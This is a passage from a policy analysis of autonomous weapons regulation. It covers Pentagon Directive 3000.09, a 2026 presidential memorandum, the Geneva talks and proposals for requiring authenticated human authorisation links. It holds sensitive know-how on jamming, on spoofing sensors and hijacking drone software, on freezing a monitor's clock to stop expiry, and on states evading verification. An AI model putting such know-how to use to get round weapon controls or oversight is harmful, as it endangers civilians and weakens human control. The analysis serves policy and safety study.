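| Headquarters software that ranks targets for an officer | No, unless it counts as part of a weapon | No |

### Operators, cables and office software

The services must certify that operators have had enough training in a weapon's capabilities and tactics to exercise appropriate judgment. They must also review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy under realistic conditions, including enemy action. For a war with heavy jamming, the training should include practice with a broken link.

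Both duties were already in the directive's 2012 text, almost word for word. Neither sets a number of training hours, a pass mark or a limit on how many drones one person may supervise. Hawley warned about badly trained Patriot crews, but a service could still certify a crew after a short course and argue that it had followed the directive.

The first row of the table follows from the directive's exclusion for "munitions manually guided by the operator", with laser- and wire-guided munitions as the examples. A fibre-optic attack drone is excluded if its pilot flies it into the target. The exclusion depends on manual guidance, not the cable, so the directive would apply to a drone that uses software to steer its final dive, even with an intact cable. If the software could also search for targets after the cable snapped, the drone would need senior review.

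This exclusion is sensible, since a weapon that a pilot steers all the way has little autonomy to regulate. It also means that the directive's requirements for clear displays and operator training do not cover some of the most common weapons in Ukraine. The list of examples is not exhaustive, so a lawyer could also apply the exclusion to a radio-controlled attack drone, as long as the drone does nothing by itself when the signal drops.

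The 2023 text also added autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems" to the 2012 list of exclusions. The directive's duty to certify operators covers only people who operate weapons, though an officer who uses Maven to approve a strike may need training under other rules.

### The order to rewrite the directive

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 called for AI agents and required officials to put the words "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. In February, the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over such terms, including, according to Just Security, the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic wanted to rule out that use and argued that current models were not reliable enough. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions the armed forces carry out.

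No US statute bans autonomous weapons in general, so an attack can be lawful even if it breaks Pentagon policy. Under an "any lawful use" contract, a supplier would have no grounds to object if the deputy secretary waived senior review or the Pentagon rewrote the directive. A contract that excluded fully autonomous weapons would give the supplier those grounds, but a private company would then be enforcing a limit on the armed forces that Congress had not passed. Neither contract would affect programs like Maven, where a person still approves the target.

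In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. He also ordered agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system the armed forces depend on. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

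The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it as needed. It doesn't specify when the monitoring must happen, so a unit that studied a drone's recordings after each mission and then corrected the software could claim to have met the definition. A stricter reading would require a link, since nobody can monitor a drone during a mission if it sends nothing back.

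The memorandum does not mention human judgment over the use of force. Its only reference to human oversight is a complaint that competitors neglect it. The section on accountability covers free speech, ideological bias and surveillance, and makes commanders answerable for obligations in those areas.

In a letter of objection dated 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned Defense Secretary Hegseth that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly troops and on civilians in countries that host US forces (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). Those countries might then restrict American bases or overflights. This would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident, so resistance to manipulation is more than a technical matter. Gallego asked six questions and wanted answers within two weeks. One was whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare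 Group, which develops these weapons, has staff assigned to preventing civilian harm. Another covered both weapons and targeting recommendations from decision-support software, so he was asking for protection that the existing directive does not give.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September. By early December 2026 the Pentagon had not published a new version, and the 2023 text was still the public rule. The milestones for the Autonomous Warfare Command that Vincent reported on 2 December do not include a new version. Members of Congress may see a rewrite before the public does, because the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The act for fiscal 2025 added yearly reports on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys.

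These laws require the Pentagon to report its choices but do not limit them. The House bill of July 2026 on verifying AI-generated targets would go further. It covers target approval, which the directive leaves to the services when the software is not part of a weapon.

The Pentagon may keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the rewrite, as it did in 2023, so the phrase alone would be little guide to how much has changed. The Pentagon could still exempt more weapons from review, or widen the definition of a target group until a drone that attacks any tank in a valley counts as semi-autonomous.

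### Three proposals for new rules

Just Security's article on the coming update argues that the Pentagon should improve definitions within the existing scheme, including by stating how tightly bound a "specific target group" has to be. That would settle whether a commander's approval still covers the tank formation if it scatters before the swarm arrives. The approval could, for example, lapse when the formation breaks up or after a set number of minutes. The swarm could then request a new decision if it had a working link. Otherwise it would have to return, and commanders would miss some of the targets they had sent it to attack.

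The article also calls for the directive to address AI elsewhere in the kill chain. Scale AI, which sells AI to the Pentagon, uses the term "agentic warfare" for systems that would plan and carry out actions in several steps. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such a system would fall among the Pentagon's categories. If the agent only makes recommendations, it is probably not a weapon. If it can also send orders to drones, the autonomy may be in the agent, while each drone looks like a semi-autonomous weapon that follows orders.

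The CSIS analysts propose classifying such software as an autonomous weapon, which would address that problem by bringing the software under the directive's rules on testing, operator training and senior review. Each substantial change to its algorithms would also require another review. Developers who update their software every few weeks would find that slow and would have a strong incentive to call every change minor.

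The proposal would not cover the software used in the most troubling cases so far. By the officers' account, a person approved each target that Lavender produced, so the program would not count as an autonomous weapon even if the review lasted only 20 seconds. The House bill deals with checking targets that AI has proposed but doesn't set rules for testing the machines that carry out the attack, so the two would work better together.

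Human Rights Watch proposes banning weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and banning autonomous weapons that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons only under meaningful human control. The second ban would be the easiest to apply because testers can check whether software detects people. The United States has repeatedly objected to the word "control" in international talks. Replacing "judgment" with "control" in the US standard would at least require the Pentagon to show that someone can influence the attack, whereas a commander's judgment before launch can meet the present standard. But people disagree about whether limits set before launch count as meaningful control, so a new directive would have to settle that too.

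### The talks in Geneva

States have been discussing the same problem under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. According to a UN transcript, the chair of a group of government experts told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Another UN transcript records Turkey's delegate saying during the group's last session that three years of work had brought states to "the threshold of consensus" on a set of elements for future rules.

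In March, ThePrint reported that the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, to ensure that their use complies with the law of war. The quoted phrase alone does not settle whether a person must be able to intervene after launch. One state could argue that rules set beforehand are enough for a ship's gun facing missiles on the open sea, while another could argue that a drone over a town needs a live link and a working abort button.

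Before the March session, some delegates complained that the text no longer included earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors the talks. One delegation wanted to prohibit any system that does not allow for human control.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive is more specific about deactivation than the phrase from the draft. It incorporates the department's AI principles, which require engineers to build in "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that show unintended behaviour. The directive doesn't specify that a person has to do this, so software that detects a fault and breaks off the attack could qualify. That would help when the link is down, but not if the software failed to detect its own mistake.

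The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Halfway through the meeting, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* had reported broad support for one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to opposition from the United States and Russia, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) adds Israel to the opponents. States agreed to further talks aimed at producing rules by 2028, but left open whether those rules would be legally binding. The convention works by consensus, so any state that resisted a treaty in November can block one again.

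## Can a required communications link keep weapons under human control?

The Geneva talks left open whether a person must be able to stop a weapon after launch. A government could settle that for its own forces by building weapons that hold their fire unless they have heard from a person recently. A precise version of this rule has two parts:

- The weapon may engage a target only while it holds an authenticated human authorisation for that target, younger than a set limit. When the authorisation expires, the weapon breaks off.
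- An abort order must reach the weapon early enough for it to turn away.

This would go well beyond US policy, which does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Even the 2012 sentence on lost links, since deleted, allowed a drone to finish an attack on a selected target, with no time limit.

### How long should an authorisation last?

Suppose a drone flies at 25 metres a second and its authorisation to attack lasts 30 seconds. The ground station renews the authorisation every second while the operator holds down a switch. If the link fails just after a renewal, the drone can fly another 25 × 30 = 750 metres and still attack.

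A shorter period stops the drone sooner, but it also makes ordinary interference more likely to end an attack the operator wants. The last column below assumes that interference destroys nine out of ten renewals at random.

| Authorisation lasts | Distance the drone can fly without contact | Chance that every renewal in one period is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 50 m | 81% |
| 10 seconds | 250 m | 35% |
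| 30 seconds | 750 m | 4% |
| 2 minutes | 3,000 m | About 1 in 300,000 |

Real jamming usually covers an area rather than destroying messages at random. The portable Russian jammers that CSIS described reach 200 or 300 metres, and the drone needs 12 seconds to cover 300 metres. A 10-second authorisation would expire 50 metres short of the target, while a 15-second one would last until impact. But if jamming covers the last 10 kilometres, the authorisation has to last almost seven minutes, and the rule then does little to keep the drone under human control.

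Longer periods also give the scene more time to change. In 30 seconds, a person walking covers about 40 metres, and a bus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 400.

An abort order takes time to work. Say the operator needs two seconds to notice a child and press the button, the message takes one second, and the drone needs two seconds to turn away. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers 125 metres in those five seconds, so the operator cannot prevent a hit if the child appears when the drone is closer than that. At 60 metres a second, the distance is 300 metres.

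A jammer beside the target is also most effective over those last few hundred metres, so the abort order may never arrive. The fallback is for the weapon's authorisation to expire, so that it aborts if it receives no signal, although this may take the full 30 seconds.

Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) built a similar rule into a simulation in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*. Two drones and a ground vehicle guard a coast, and they respond to an intruding drone only if a human authorisation for that intruder and a confirmed detection of it are valid at the same time. The authorisation lasts 15 seconds and each detection lasts 10. When the simulated supervisor refused authorisation, no response began in any of 20 runs, although the sensors confirmed the threat an average of 43 times per run.

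Approval given within 10 seconds of the first confirmation always led to a response. Approval given after 20 seconds never did, because the camera had lost the intruder and the last confirmation had expired. The expiry period therefore limits how long a person can take to decide, as well as how long the machine can act. Borghoff and colleagues recommend considering the expected decision time when setting it.

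They also found a flaw in their own timing. The 10 seconds started when the software confirmed the threat, so a camera image that was two seconds old counted as new. The count should start when the camera takes the image. Likewise, the attack drone's 30 seconds should start when its camera took the picture the operator judged. If the video arrives three seconds late and the clock starts when the operator presses the button, the drone can fly an extra 75 metres.

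### Why an army might want a tether

A rule like this is easy to test, unlike the Pentagon's standard of human judgment. Engineers can cut the link at a known point on a firing range and measure how far the drone flies before it aborts.

Schwencke (2026) argues in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether* that the United States has reasons of national interest, as well as ethical ones, to have a person supervise the weapon. WorldNetDaily republished the article from RealClear's wire service on 20 September. His position is compatible with a weaker rule than the one above, however, because a human on the loop only supervises, whereas the rule above prevents the weapon from attacking without a current authorisation.

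There are practical reasons to require a communications link. A commander who learns that friendly troops have entered the area can recall drones already in the air. A president who agrees to a ceasefire can be fairly sure that no drone will attack 20 minutes later. Governments that host American bases may tolerate armed drones more readily if someone can recall them, which bears on Senator Gallego's warning about losing access to those bases. The United States also has more military satellites and relay aircraft than most opponents, so it could maintain a link in places where they could not.

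But depending on a communications link gives an enemy something to attack. CSIS calls this tether the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share. Otenli (2026) warns in *The vulnerability of autonomous warfare systems* that operations depend on links, signals, position fixes and software services that an adversary has every incentive to deny.

### The nuclear precedent

Armed forces have accepted technical locks on nuclear weapons since the 1960s. One such lock, the permissive action link, keeps a warhead from arming until someone enters the correct code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered his agencies to procure these devices for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. According to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, which reproduces descriptions of archival documents, one purpose was to stop an "individual psychotic"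 from using a weapon.

Nuclear commanders want a weapon that always works when the president orders it and never works otherwise. Locks that prevent unauthorized use also make it harder to ensure that an ordered launch will work, because an enemy might destroy the headquarters that holds the codes. An article in War on the Rocks argues that no command system can reconcile the flexibility that war requires with tight control over nuclear weapons. The political scientist Vipin Narang concludes, in a report listed by the Institute for Security and Technology, that all nuclear states give up exclusive control at some point, and that the question is when. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that giving lower-level commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis is dangerous because it makes nuclear use more likely, even when neither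 side crosses a formal red line.

The same conflict applies to a drone. A two-second authorisation almost guarantees that the drone will not attack after losing contact, but it also makes the drone unreliable. A two-minute authorisation makes it more reliable but also more likely to attack after losing contact. The precedent also shows that an army can use hardware, instead of relying on orders, to separate possession of a weapon from the authority to use it.

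But a permissive action link operates before launch, when the crew can usually talk to headquarters. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight. Cold War bombers are a closer match, because their crews flew towards the Soviet Union and turned back at a set point unless they received an authenticated order to continue. A bomber that turned back could fly again the next day, whereas a small attack drone may not have enough battery to get home.

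A bigger difference is the number of weapons. The United States manages codes for a few thousand warheads. In Ukraine, CSIS reports, drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, and in October 2025 alone Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities. An army that relied on drones this heavily would need keys for hundreds of thousands of weapons, and the enemy would recover many of those weapons from fields. A secure chip and timer costing $20 (an invented figure) would add almost nothing to the price of a nuclear warhead but 5% to the price of a $400 drone.

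Because an unauthorised nuclear explosion would be catastrophic, governments also accept some risk that a nuclear weapon will fail. One drone's mistake usually kills far fewer people, while nearby soldiers suffer the consequences every day when drones turn back. Political commitments reflect this difference. According to the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear command and control*, US law requires "positive human action" to carry out a president's nuclear orders, and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 on the need for human control over nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks have produced no comparable commitment on drones.

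### Jamming disarms whoever complies

Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises US forces to assume that most future operations will have poor connectivity or none. The National Interest's *How to Beat Russia and China on the Battlefield* concludes that robots must not stop or "even simply return home" when they lose command guidance. A link requirement would force them to stop or return home, which would give the enemy a new reason to acquire jammers.

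The brigade example from the discussion of jamming gives a rough estimate of how much a required link would reduce the number of hits. If drones that lose contact may search for targets, the brigade scores 58 hits and destroys six civilian vehicles. If they may only finish attacks on targets their operators had locked on to, as under a rule with a generous expiry period, it scores 46, about a fifth fewer. If they must break off at once, as under a strict rule, it scores 28, a drop of more than half.

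A link that carries only permission can also work with much less bandwidth than a link for piloting. C4ISRNET's *To understand autonomous weapons, think about electronic warfare* (2018) reports that CODE, a US research programme on drone swarms under jamming, told developers to expect no more than 50 kilobits per second back to a human commander. At that rate, a 20-kilobyte snapshot of a target takes about three seconds to arrive. The authorisation might need fifty bytes, or 400 bits.

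An authorisation message is short, so a transmitter can send it slowly and put more energy into each bit. If piloting takes 10,000 bits a second and authorisation takes 400, each authorisation bit can carry 25 times the energy, enough to cancel the advantage of a jammer five times closer to the weapon than the operator is. That helps over most of the flight but not in the last few hundred metres, where the jammer may be 30 times closer.

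Drones without a link are vulnerable too. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that an opponent can manipulate autonomous weapons by feeding them misleading data. An enemy with no radio link to jam can still paint a lorry so that the recognition software mistakes it for a launcher, and nobody would be watching to catch the mistake.

These replies reduce the disadvantage of complying but do not remove it, and a side that ignores the rule avoids it entirely. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* lists other attractions of dropping the operator, including relief for armies short of personnel. Spending plans also favor autonomy, with the Pentagon asking for about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal 2027, up from roughly $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts. A government in the middle of a war it might lose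 would probably suspend a link requirement that reduced its hits by a fifth, unless the enemy was observing one too.

### Transmissions reveal positions

Anything that transmits can attract a missile, and Russia's Rubicon unit already hunts Ukrainian drone operators by locating their antennas. But the authorisation only has to travel one way, so the drone can receive it without transmitting. The operator can send it through a relay or from an antenna some distance away. A 400-bit message sent at 50 kilobits per second takes 8 milliseconds. If it is repeated every ten seconds, the transmitter is on less than 0.1% of the time.

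Sending a message in a short burst makes it easier to jam than sending it slowly, so designers have to decide whether jamming or detection is the worse threat. A silent drone also sends no pictures, so its operator can keep renewing permission but can't see whether a bus has pulled up beside the target. The drone therefore has to transmit at least once before the attack. A stealthy aircraft could send one snapshot and then stop transmitting. An underwater drone usually can't send one without coming near the surface, because radio barely penetrates seawater.

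### Someone could hijack the link

A weapon that accepts commands by radio may also accept false ones. Ukrainian jammers exploited this by sending Russian drones a false command to reconnect. Responsible Statecraft describes a hypothetical future in which an attacker remotely disables a US force before it sets off.

Cryptography is a good defence against plain forgery. The ground station uses a secret key to compute a short code from each message, and the drone accepts the message only if the code matches. A counter in the message stops an enemy from replaying a recorded authorisation. Each drone should have its own key, so that an enemy who recovers one drone does not get the keys to the rest. Engineers can also limit this channel to two messages, permit and abort, so that someone with a stolen key can't use it to steer the drone.

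Abort orders need the same protection. If anyone could send one, a single transmitter could send a whole swarm home.

Authentication protects an order but not the information it is based on. In another test, Borghoff and colleagues fed forged radar, radio and camera reports of a nonexistent intruder into their system. The software confirmed the threat in all 10 runs. The only remaining barrier was the simulated supervisor's approval, which was genuine, and a response followed every time the supervisor gave it.

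### A software update could remove the rule overnight

An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2024) praised Bullfrog, a gun that shoots down drones, and recommended weapons with two modes, one with a human in the loop and one fully autonomous. An army with such weapons could comply with a link requirement in peacetime and later stop complying by changing a setting.

The best reply is to move the check out of the software that flies the drone. Borghoff and colleagues tested an attack in which someone takes over that software and steers the drone at a building. Each drone had a safety monitor that could veto dangerous commands. The drone hit the building in all 10 runs when the hijacked software was responsible for applying the veto, but stopped about six metres short every time when a separate gate stood between that software and the autopilot. The gate checked distance, tilt and battery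 charge rather than authorisations, and everything ran on one computer, so the experiment supports the principle but doesn't show that a gate for authorisations would withstand a real attack. In an armed drone, a similar gate could control the circuit that arms the warhead.

The gate's clock needs protection too. When the experimenters froze the monitor's clock at a plausible time, the monitor never detected that its sensors had stopped reporting. Freezing a weapon's clock in the same way would stop its authorisation from expiring. A simple free-running timer on the gate would prevent this.

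*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes legal and cryptographic controls. A registry would record the approved state of each system's software, and an unauthorised change would trigger revocation. Some uses of force would also need separate permission from several officers. The proposal leaves its application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper.

None of this can stop a government from removing its own lock, but a hardware lock slows it down. A software update could reach 100,000 drones in a night. If a technician needs 10 minutes to bypass the hardware lock on each drone, the same fleet would take about 16,700 hours, or about four weeks for 100 technicians working 40 hours a week. During those weeks allies, legislators or the enemy might notice, and a single officer could not do it on impulse.

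### A link proves contact, not judgment

A drone can receive a recent, authentic authorisation from someone who has not looked at the screen. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Horowitz, treats generals who trust their dashboards too much as a greater danger than killer drones. A perfect link would deliver orders based on that misplaced trust to the weapon faster.

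Tightening the rule can make this worse. If one operator supervises 20 drones and must renew each authorisation by hand every 30 seconds, the operator has a second and a half for each renewal. Cutting the period to 10 seconds leaves half a second. It is better for the operator to judge each target once, properly, and for the ground station to renew the authorisation automatically for as long as the operator holds down a switch. But the drone then receives the same signal from a switch that is stuck or taped down as from one held by an attentive operator.

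The authorisation may not come from a person. *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), summarising the CSIS analysis, describes software that already assigns targets and sequences fires across hundreds of platforms. If that software also issues the authorisation, each drone can be in constant contact with its headquarters without anyone there having chosen its target.

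A designer can narrow these gaps by putting the signing key on a card that belongs to a named officer. The designer can also include in the authorisation a fingerprint of the image the officer saw, so that investigators can later check what was on the screen. A related bill, the Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the Pentagon to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating the use of force. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) supports the aim but argues that the answer can't be reduced to who clicks last. A link requirement can guarantee only that someone is in a position to intervene. Whether that person has the time and information to intervene well depends on the review rules and staffing at headquarters.

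### Could rivals check each other?

Gubrud and Altmann (2013) set out the first compliance scheme of this kind in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. They begin with a fear common to every arms agreement, that a violator will gain an advantage in war. Verification has to make the risk of cheating outweigh that advantage.

Inspection worked for nuclear weapons partly because inspectors could count large objects. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) says the superpowers first tracked each other's weapons by satellite and later also declared the numbers, types and locations of their own. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds that inspectors confirmed the number of warheads on deployed missiles and that the nuclear watchdog puts tamper-evident seals on material. Satellite images cannot show whether a drone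 complies with a link requirement. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that efforts to detect misuse have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and evades monitoring.

A separate gate gives inspectors hardware to examine. They could open drones at random, check the seal on the gate and cut the link on a test range. If 1,000 of 100,000 declared drones had a bypass, a sample of 300 would reveal at least one with 95% probability. But the sample can't include drones the state never declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) observes that a cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected, and undeclared drones are the obvious choice here. Monitoring large data centres would not rule this out, because small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military uses.

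Altmann (2024) argues in *Verification Is Possible* that secure records can help prove that a person controlled a particular attack by an armed uncrewed vehicle. For example, a ground station could store each authorisation with its image and time, and send a digital fingerprint of the day's file to a neutral body. If that body later asked about a strike on a petrol station, the state would have to produce a file that matched the fingerprint. A state could still leave an illegal attack out of the file or have an officer approve targets without looking. It might also refuse to hand over wartime video that reveals its tactics.

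In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose combining records with routine inspections and national intelligence. They think this would deter cheating because the military benefits of a violation are uncertain. Their argument is less convincing since the war in Ukraine, where both sides have found autonomy useful against jamming.

The war has also shown that observed behaviour can be good evidence. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in late 2025 had no external communication system, so they could not have received an authorisation or an abort order. Under a link requirement, this alone would be a violation if the drones could attack. Investigators would not need to prove that software had chosen a target, which is the hard part of the existing cases. Enemy jamming would also test compliance every day. If a drone flew for five minutes through complete jamming and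 then chased a moving car, that would be strong evidence of a breach, unless it had a cable or satellite link that observers had missed.

The presence of a receiver proves much less, since a drone may carry one without using it. Rivals could therefore detect crude violations after the fact, but they could not rule out a stockpile of weapons that switch to full autonomy when war begins.

### Which weapons could bear the rule?

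Different weapons would lose very different amounts of usefulness.

| Weapon | Could it bear the rule? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Large reusable combat drone | Yes, with satellite or aircraft relays | Transmissions may reveal a stealthy aircraft |
| Small attack drone on a fibre-optic cable | Yes, even with a short expiry period | The cable may snap |
| Small attack drone on radio | Yes, if the period covers the final jammed stretch | Jamming along the whole front |
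| Ship's defensive gun or interceptor | Only the abort part | No time to authorise each target |
| Long-range homing missile | Only if the authorisation lasts for the whole flight | Many existing missiles have no link after launch |
| Underwater drone | Mostly no | Radio barely penetrates seawater |

Large aircraft are the best place to start requiring a communications link. *Autonodyne's Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo* (Singsit, 2026) describes a demonstration in California that combined human-machine teaming with a data link reaching beyond the horizon. The MQ-20 is a reusable jet-powered drone that can return to base, so a lapsed authorisation would end the mission without losing the aircraft. A demonstration over an American test range is little evidence of how the link would perform under jamming, but an aircraft of that size can carry several kinds of radio.

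On a warship, the abort order can travel from the control room to the gun through a cable, which an enemy can't jam from outside. The crew can't authorise fire at each incoming missile in the few seconds available, but they can keep a switch that stops the gun at once.

The effect of a link requirement depends heavily on its wording, as homing missiles show. A missile that flies 100 kilometres at 300 metres a second is in the air for more than five minutes. A universal 30-second limit would ban many anti-ship missiles that navies have carried for decades, so most navies would reject it. An exemption for targets that a person selected before launch would permit those missiles, but it would also let a drone finish its attack however long ago it lost contact.

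## How can people keep control when no link can be assumed?

An underwater drone, a homing missile or an attack drone facing jammers along a whole front may receive nothing from its operator after launch. In that case, people can control it only through what they decide before launch. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) calls this "control-by-design", as opposed to the power to stop an engagement that has begun.

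Armed forces have used weapons like this for decades. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) gives the example of long-range anti-ship missiles that pick one ship out of a group, within limits that operators set in advance. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that such weapons already attack missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under supervision. It warns that armed forces are loosening the constraints on where they use these weapons and what they target with them.

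### Limits on area, time, targets and attacks

The expert group in Geneva listed the main limits in its *Rolling Text* (2025). States would restrict what types of target a weapon can attack by itself, for how long, in what area and how many times. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission limits without a person. States would also make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself, which is the only one of these two options that works without a link.

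Article 36 (2025), the group that first called for meaningful human control, counts these limits among the core elements of such control. Turkey's delegate went further, according to a United Nations transcript, and said the text should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. None of this is binding yet. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate" in the final report of the November conference.

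To illustrate what the limits do, a commander might, for example, send a drone to hunt for rocket launchers over 10 square kilometres. The area has two civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and the drone's software mistakes 1% of them for launchers.

expected wrong identifications = vehicles per square kilometre × area × error rate

That gives 2 × 10 × 0.01, or 0.2 expected mistakes. Over 100 square kilometres, the expected number is 2. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one rises from 18% to 87%.

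The formula assumes that no vehicles enter or leave the area during the search. If another 60 vehicles drive into the smaller area every hour, a drone that searches for an hour encounters 80 vehicles instead of 20, and the expected number of mistakes rises to 0.8. Limiting the search to ten minutes would keep it to 0.3.

Limiting the type of target can reduce the error rate itself. A working radar transmits, so software that searches only for active radars might mistake one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a radar. That would help as much as making the area ten times smaller.

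A limit on the number of attacks caps the damage if the other estimates are wrong. A drone with one warhead can hit one vehicle at most. Groups are harder to limit, because drones that can't contact each other can't keep a joint count of attacks. A commander who wants no more than three attacks has to divide them among the drones before launch, for example by sending three drones with one warhead each.

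When its time runs out, the drone also has to become harmless. If it lands without disarming, it leaves a live warhead in a field. If it blows itself up in the air, the fragments fall on whatever is below, so planners need to choose where the flight ends as well as when.

### Four proposals for commanding without a link

Four recent proposals describe how commanders could set limits like these. None of them reports a trial with real weapons.

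Carey's article for the Lieber Institute proposes dividing the battlefield into cells on a map. The commander would give each cell a risk class, a limit on autonomy and a time window, and each type of drone would have a certified rating. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a suitably rated drone could choose its own targets until the window closes. In a cell with a hospital, it would need a higher rating to choose its own targets, or a person in direct control. A lower-rated drone without a link therefore couldn't attack there.

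Carey's model is the kill box, a grid square in which commanders already permit fire for a set period. A drone can follow a map of such squares under jamming because it needs only a clock and an estimate of its own position. When a time window expires, the drone switches to its most restrictive mode.

But the position estimate gets worse during the flight. If the error grows by 20 metres a minute without satellite navigation, after 25 minutes the drone could be 500 metres from its estimated position, so it has to stay that far inside every boundary. In a cell two kilometres square, that leaves only one of the four square kilometres usable. Carey would refuse to certify a drone for any cell too small to allow for its navigation error.

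In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) apply mission command to a machine. The machine offers the commander options, repeats the order back and works out the details. Devitt's *Meaningful human command* (2023) used the same phrase for a set of directives that people write before deployment, like a patient's instructions about future medical care.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their version with a fictional ground vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed, and to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without approval. The commander approves the change when the vehicle is partway along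 the new route.

The story ends well, and the chapter presents the vehicle's choice as a "failsafe-mode action at a higher level of autonomy". In Carey's scheme, a fail-safe machine instead loses freedom when its permission runs out. Each meaning suits its own example, because stopping might have killed the wounded soldier, whereas an attack drone that stops usually only misses one target. A requirement that specifies only "fail-safe behaviour" would allow a machine to gain or lose autonomy.

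The remaining two proposals come from Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University. Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* describes their idea of building a commander's intent into the software as constraints and weights. They picture a machine's behaviour as a spectrum of slow and fast components, like the sound fed into an audio equaliser. Slow components, such as the mission's aim and policy limits, stay at full strength. The weights turn fast components, such as reactions to a sudden opportunity, up or down according to the situation.

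That might work for a drone's speed or how much risk it takes, which are matters of degree. But the software must reach a yes or no decision on whether to strike, and the article doesn't explain how the weights produce one. It also uses the same symbol for the machine's actual behaviour in the text and for supervisory constraints in the figure, so a tester wouldn't know which to measure.

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) sort systems into five levels of autonomy and match each to a form of human involvement. At the lowest level, people interpret and check the software's output. At the fourth, the machine selects and carries out actions within a defined mission, and people exercise authority through its design and authorisation. At the fifth, only institutional control, validation before deployment and limits in doctrine remain. They argue that risk grows when people become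 less engaged, not simply because autonomy increases.

Annett and Giordano also want mandatory checkpoints where a person decides before a situation escalates. Without a link, a machine that reaches a checkpoint has to stop, but they don't say whether it should.

| Proposal | What the commander does | What the software does | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone maps | Classifies each cell and sets its ceiling and time window | Obeys the loaded map and becomes more restrictive when a window closes | Certifies the system's rating and measures its navigation error |
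| Meaningful human command | States the aim, priorities, limits and reasons to report back | Plans within the limits and repeats the order back | Certifies the machine for that kind of mission |
| Synthesized Command and Control | Sets the constraints and weights | Applies them as conditions change | Validates the weights and the points where control shifts |
| Levels of involvement | Matches autonomy to risk and sets checkpoints | Shows its outputs clearly and keeps logs | Validates the system before deployment |

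Zone maps would be the easiest to turn into a requirement, because a tester can put a target 100 metres outside a boundary and see whether the drone attacks it. Hepworth and colleagues' scheme requires a machine that can interpret an order, and they list greater autonomy as a necessary condition. An army that wanted tighter control over simple drones would therefore have to buy a more complicated machine.

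### Can a weapon that nobody watches be under control?

All four proposals assume that decisions before launch can amount to real control. Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, defends that assumption in *Ethics and Information Technology* (Wood 2026). He argues that someone who sets a thermostat controls the temperature without watching the heating. Soldiers likewise plant anti-tank mines and fire long-range artillery, although they can't call back a shell. If control had to be live, these weapons would be wrong in themselves, and so would missile defences that react too fast for anyone to approve each shot.

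Wood therefore thinks human control depends on whether people set the rules a weapon follows, which he calls the "policy loop", a term from Sean Welsh. They need not take part in the "firing loop", where the weapon applies those rules. He also points out that an "attack" in international law can mean a larger operation, so people can control an attack without controlling every strike.

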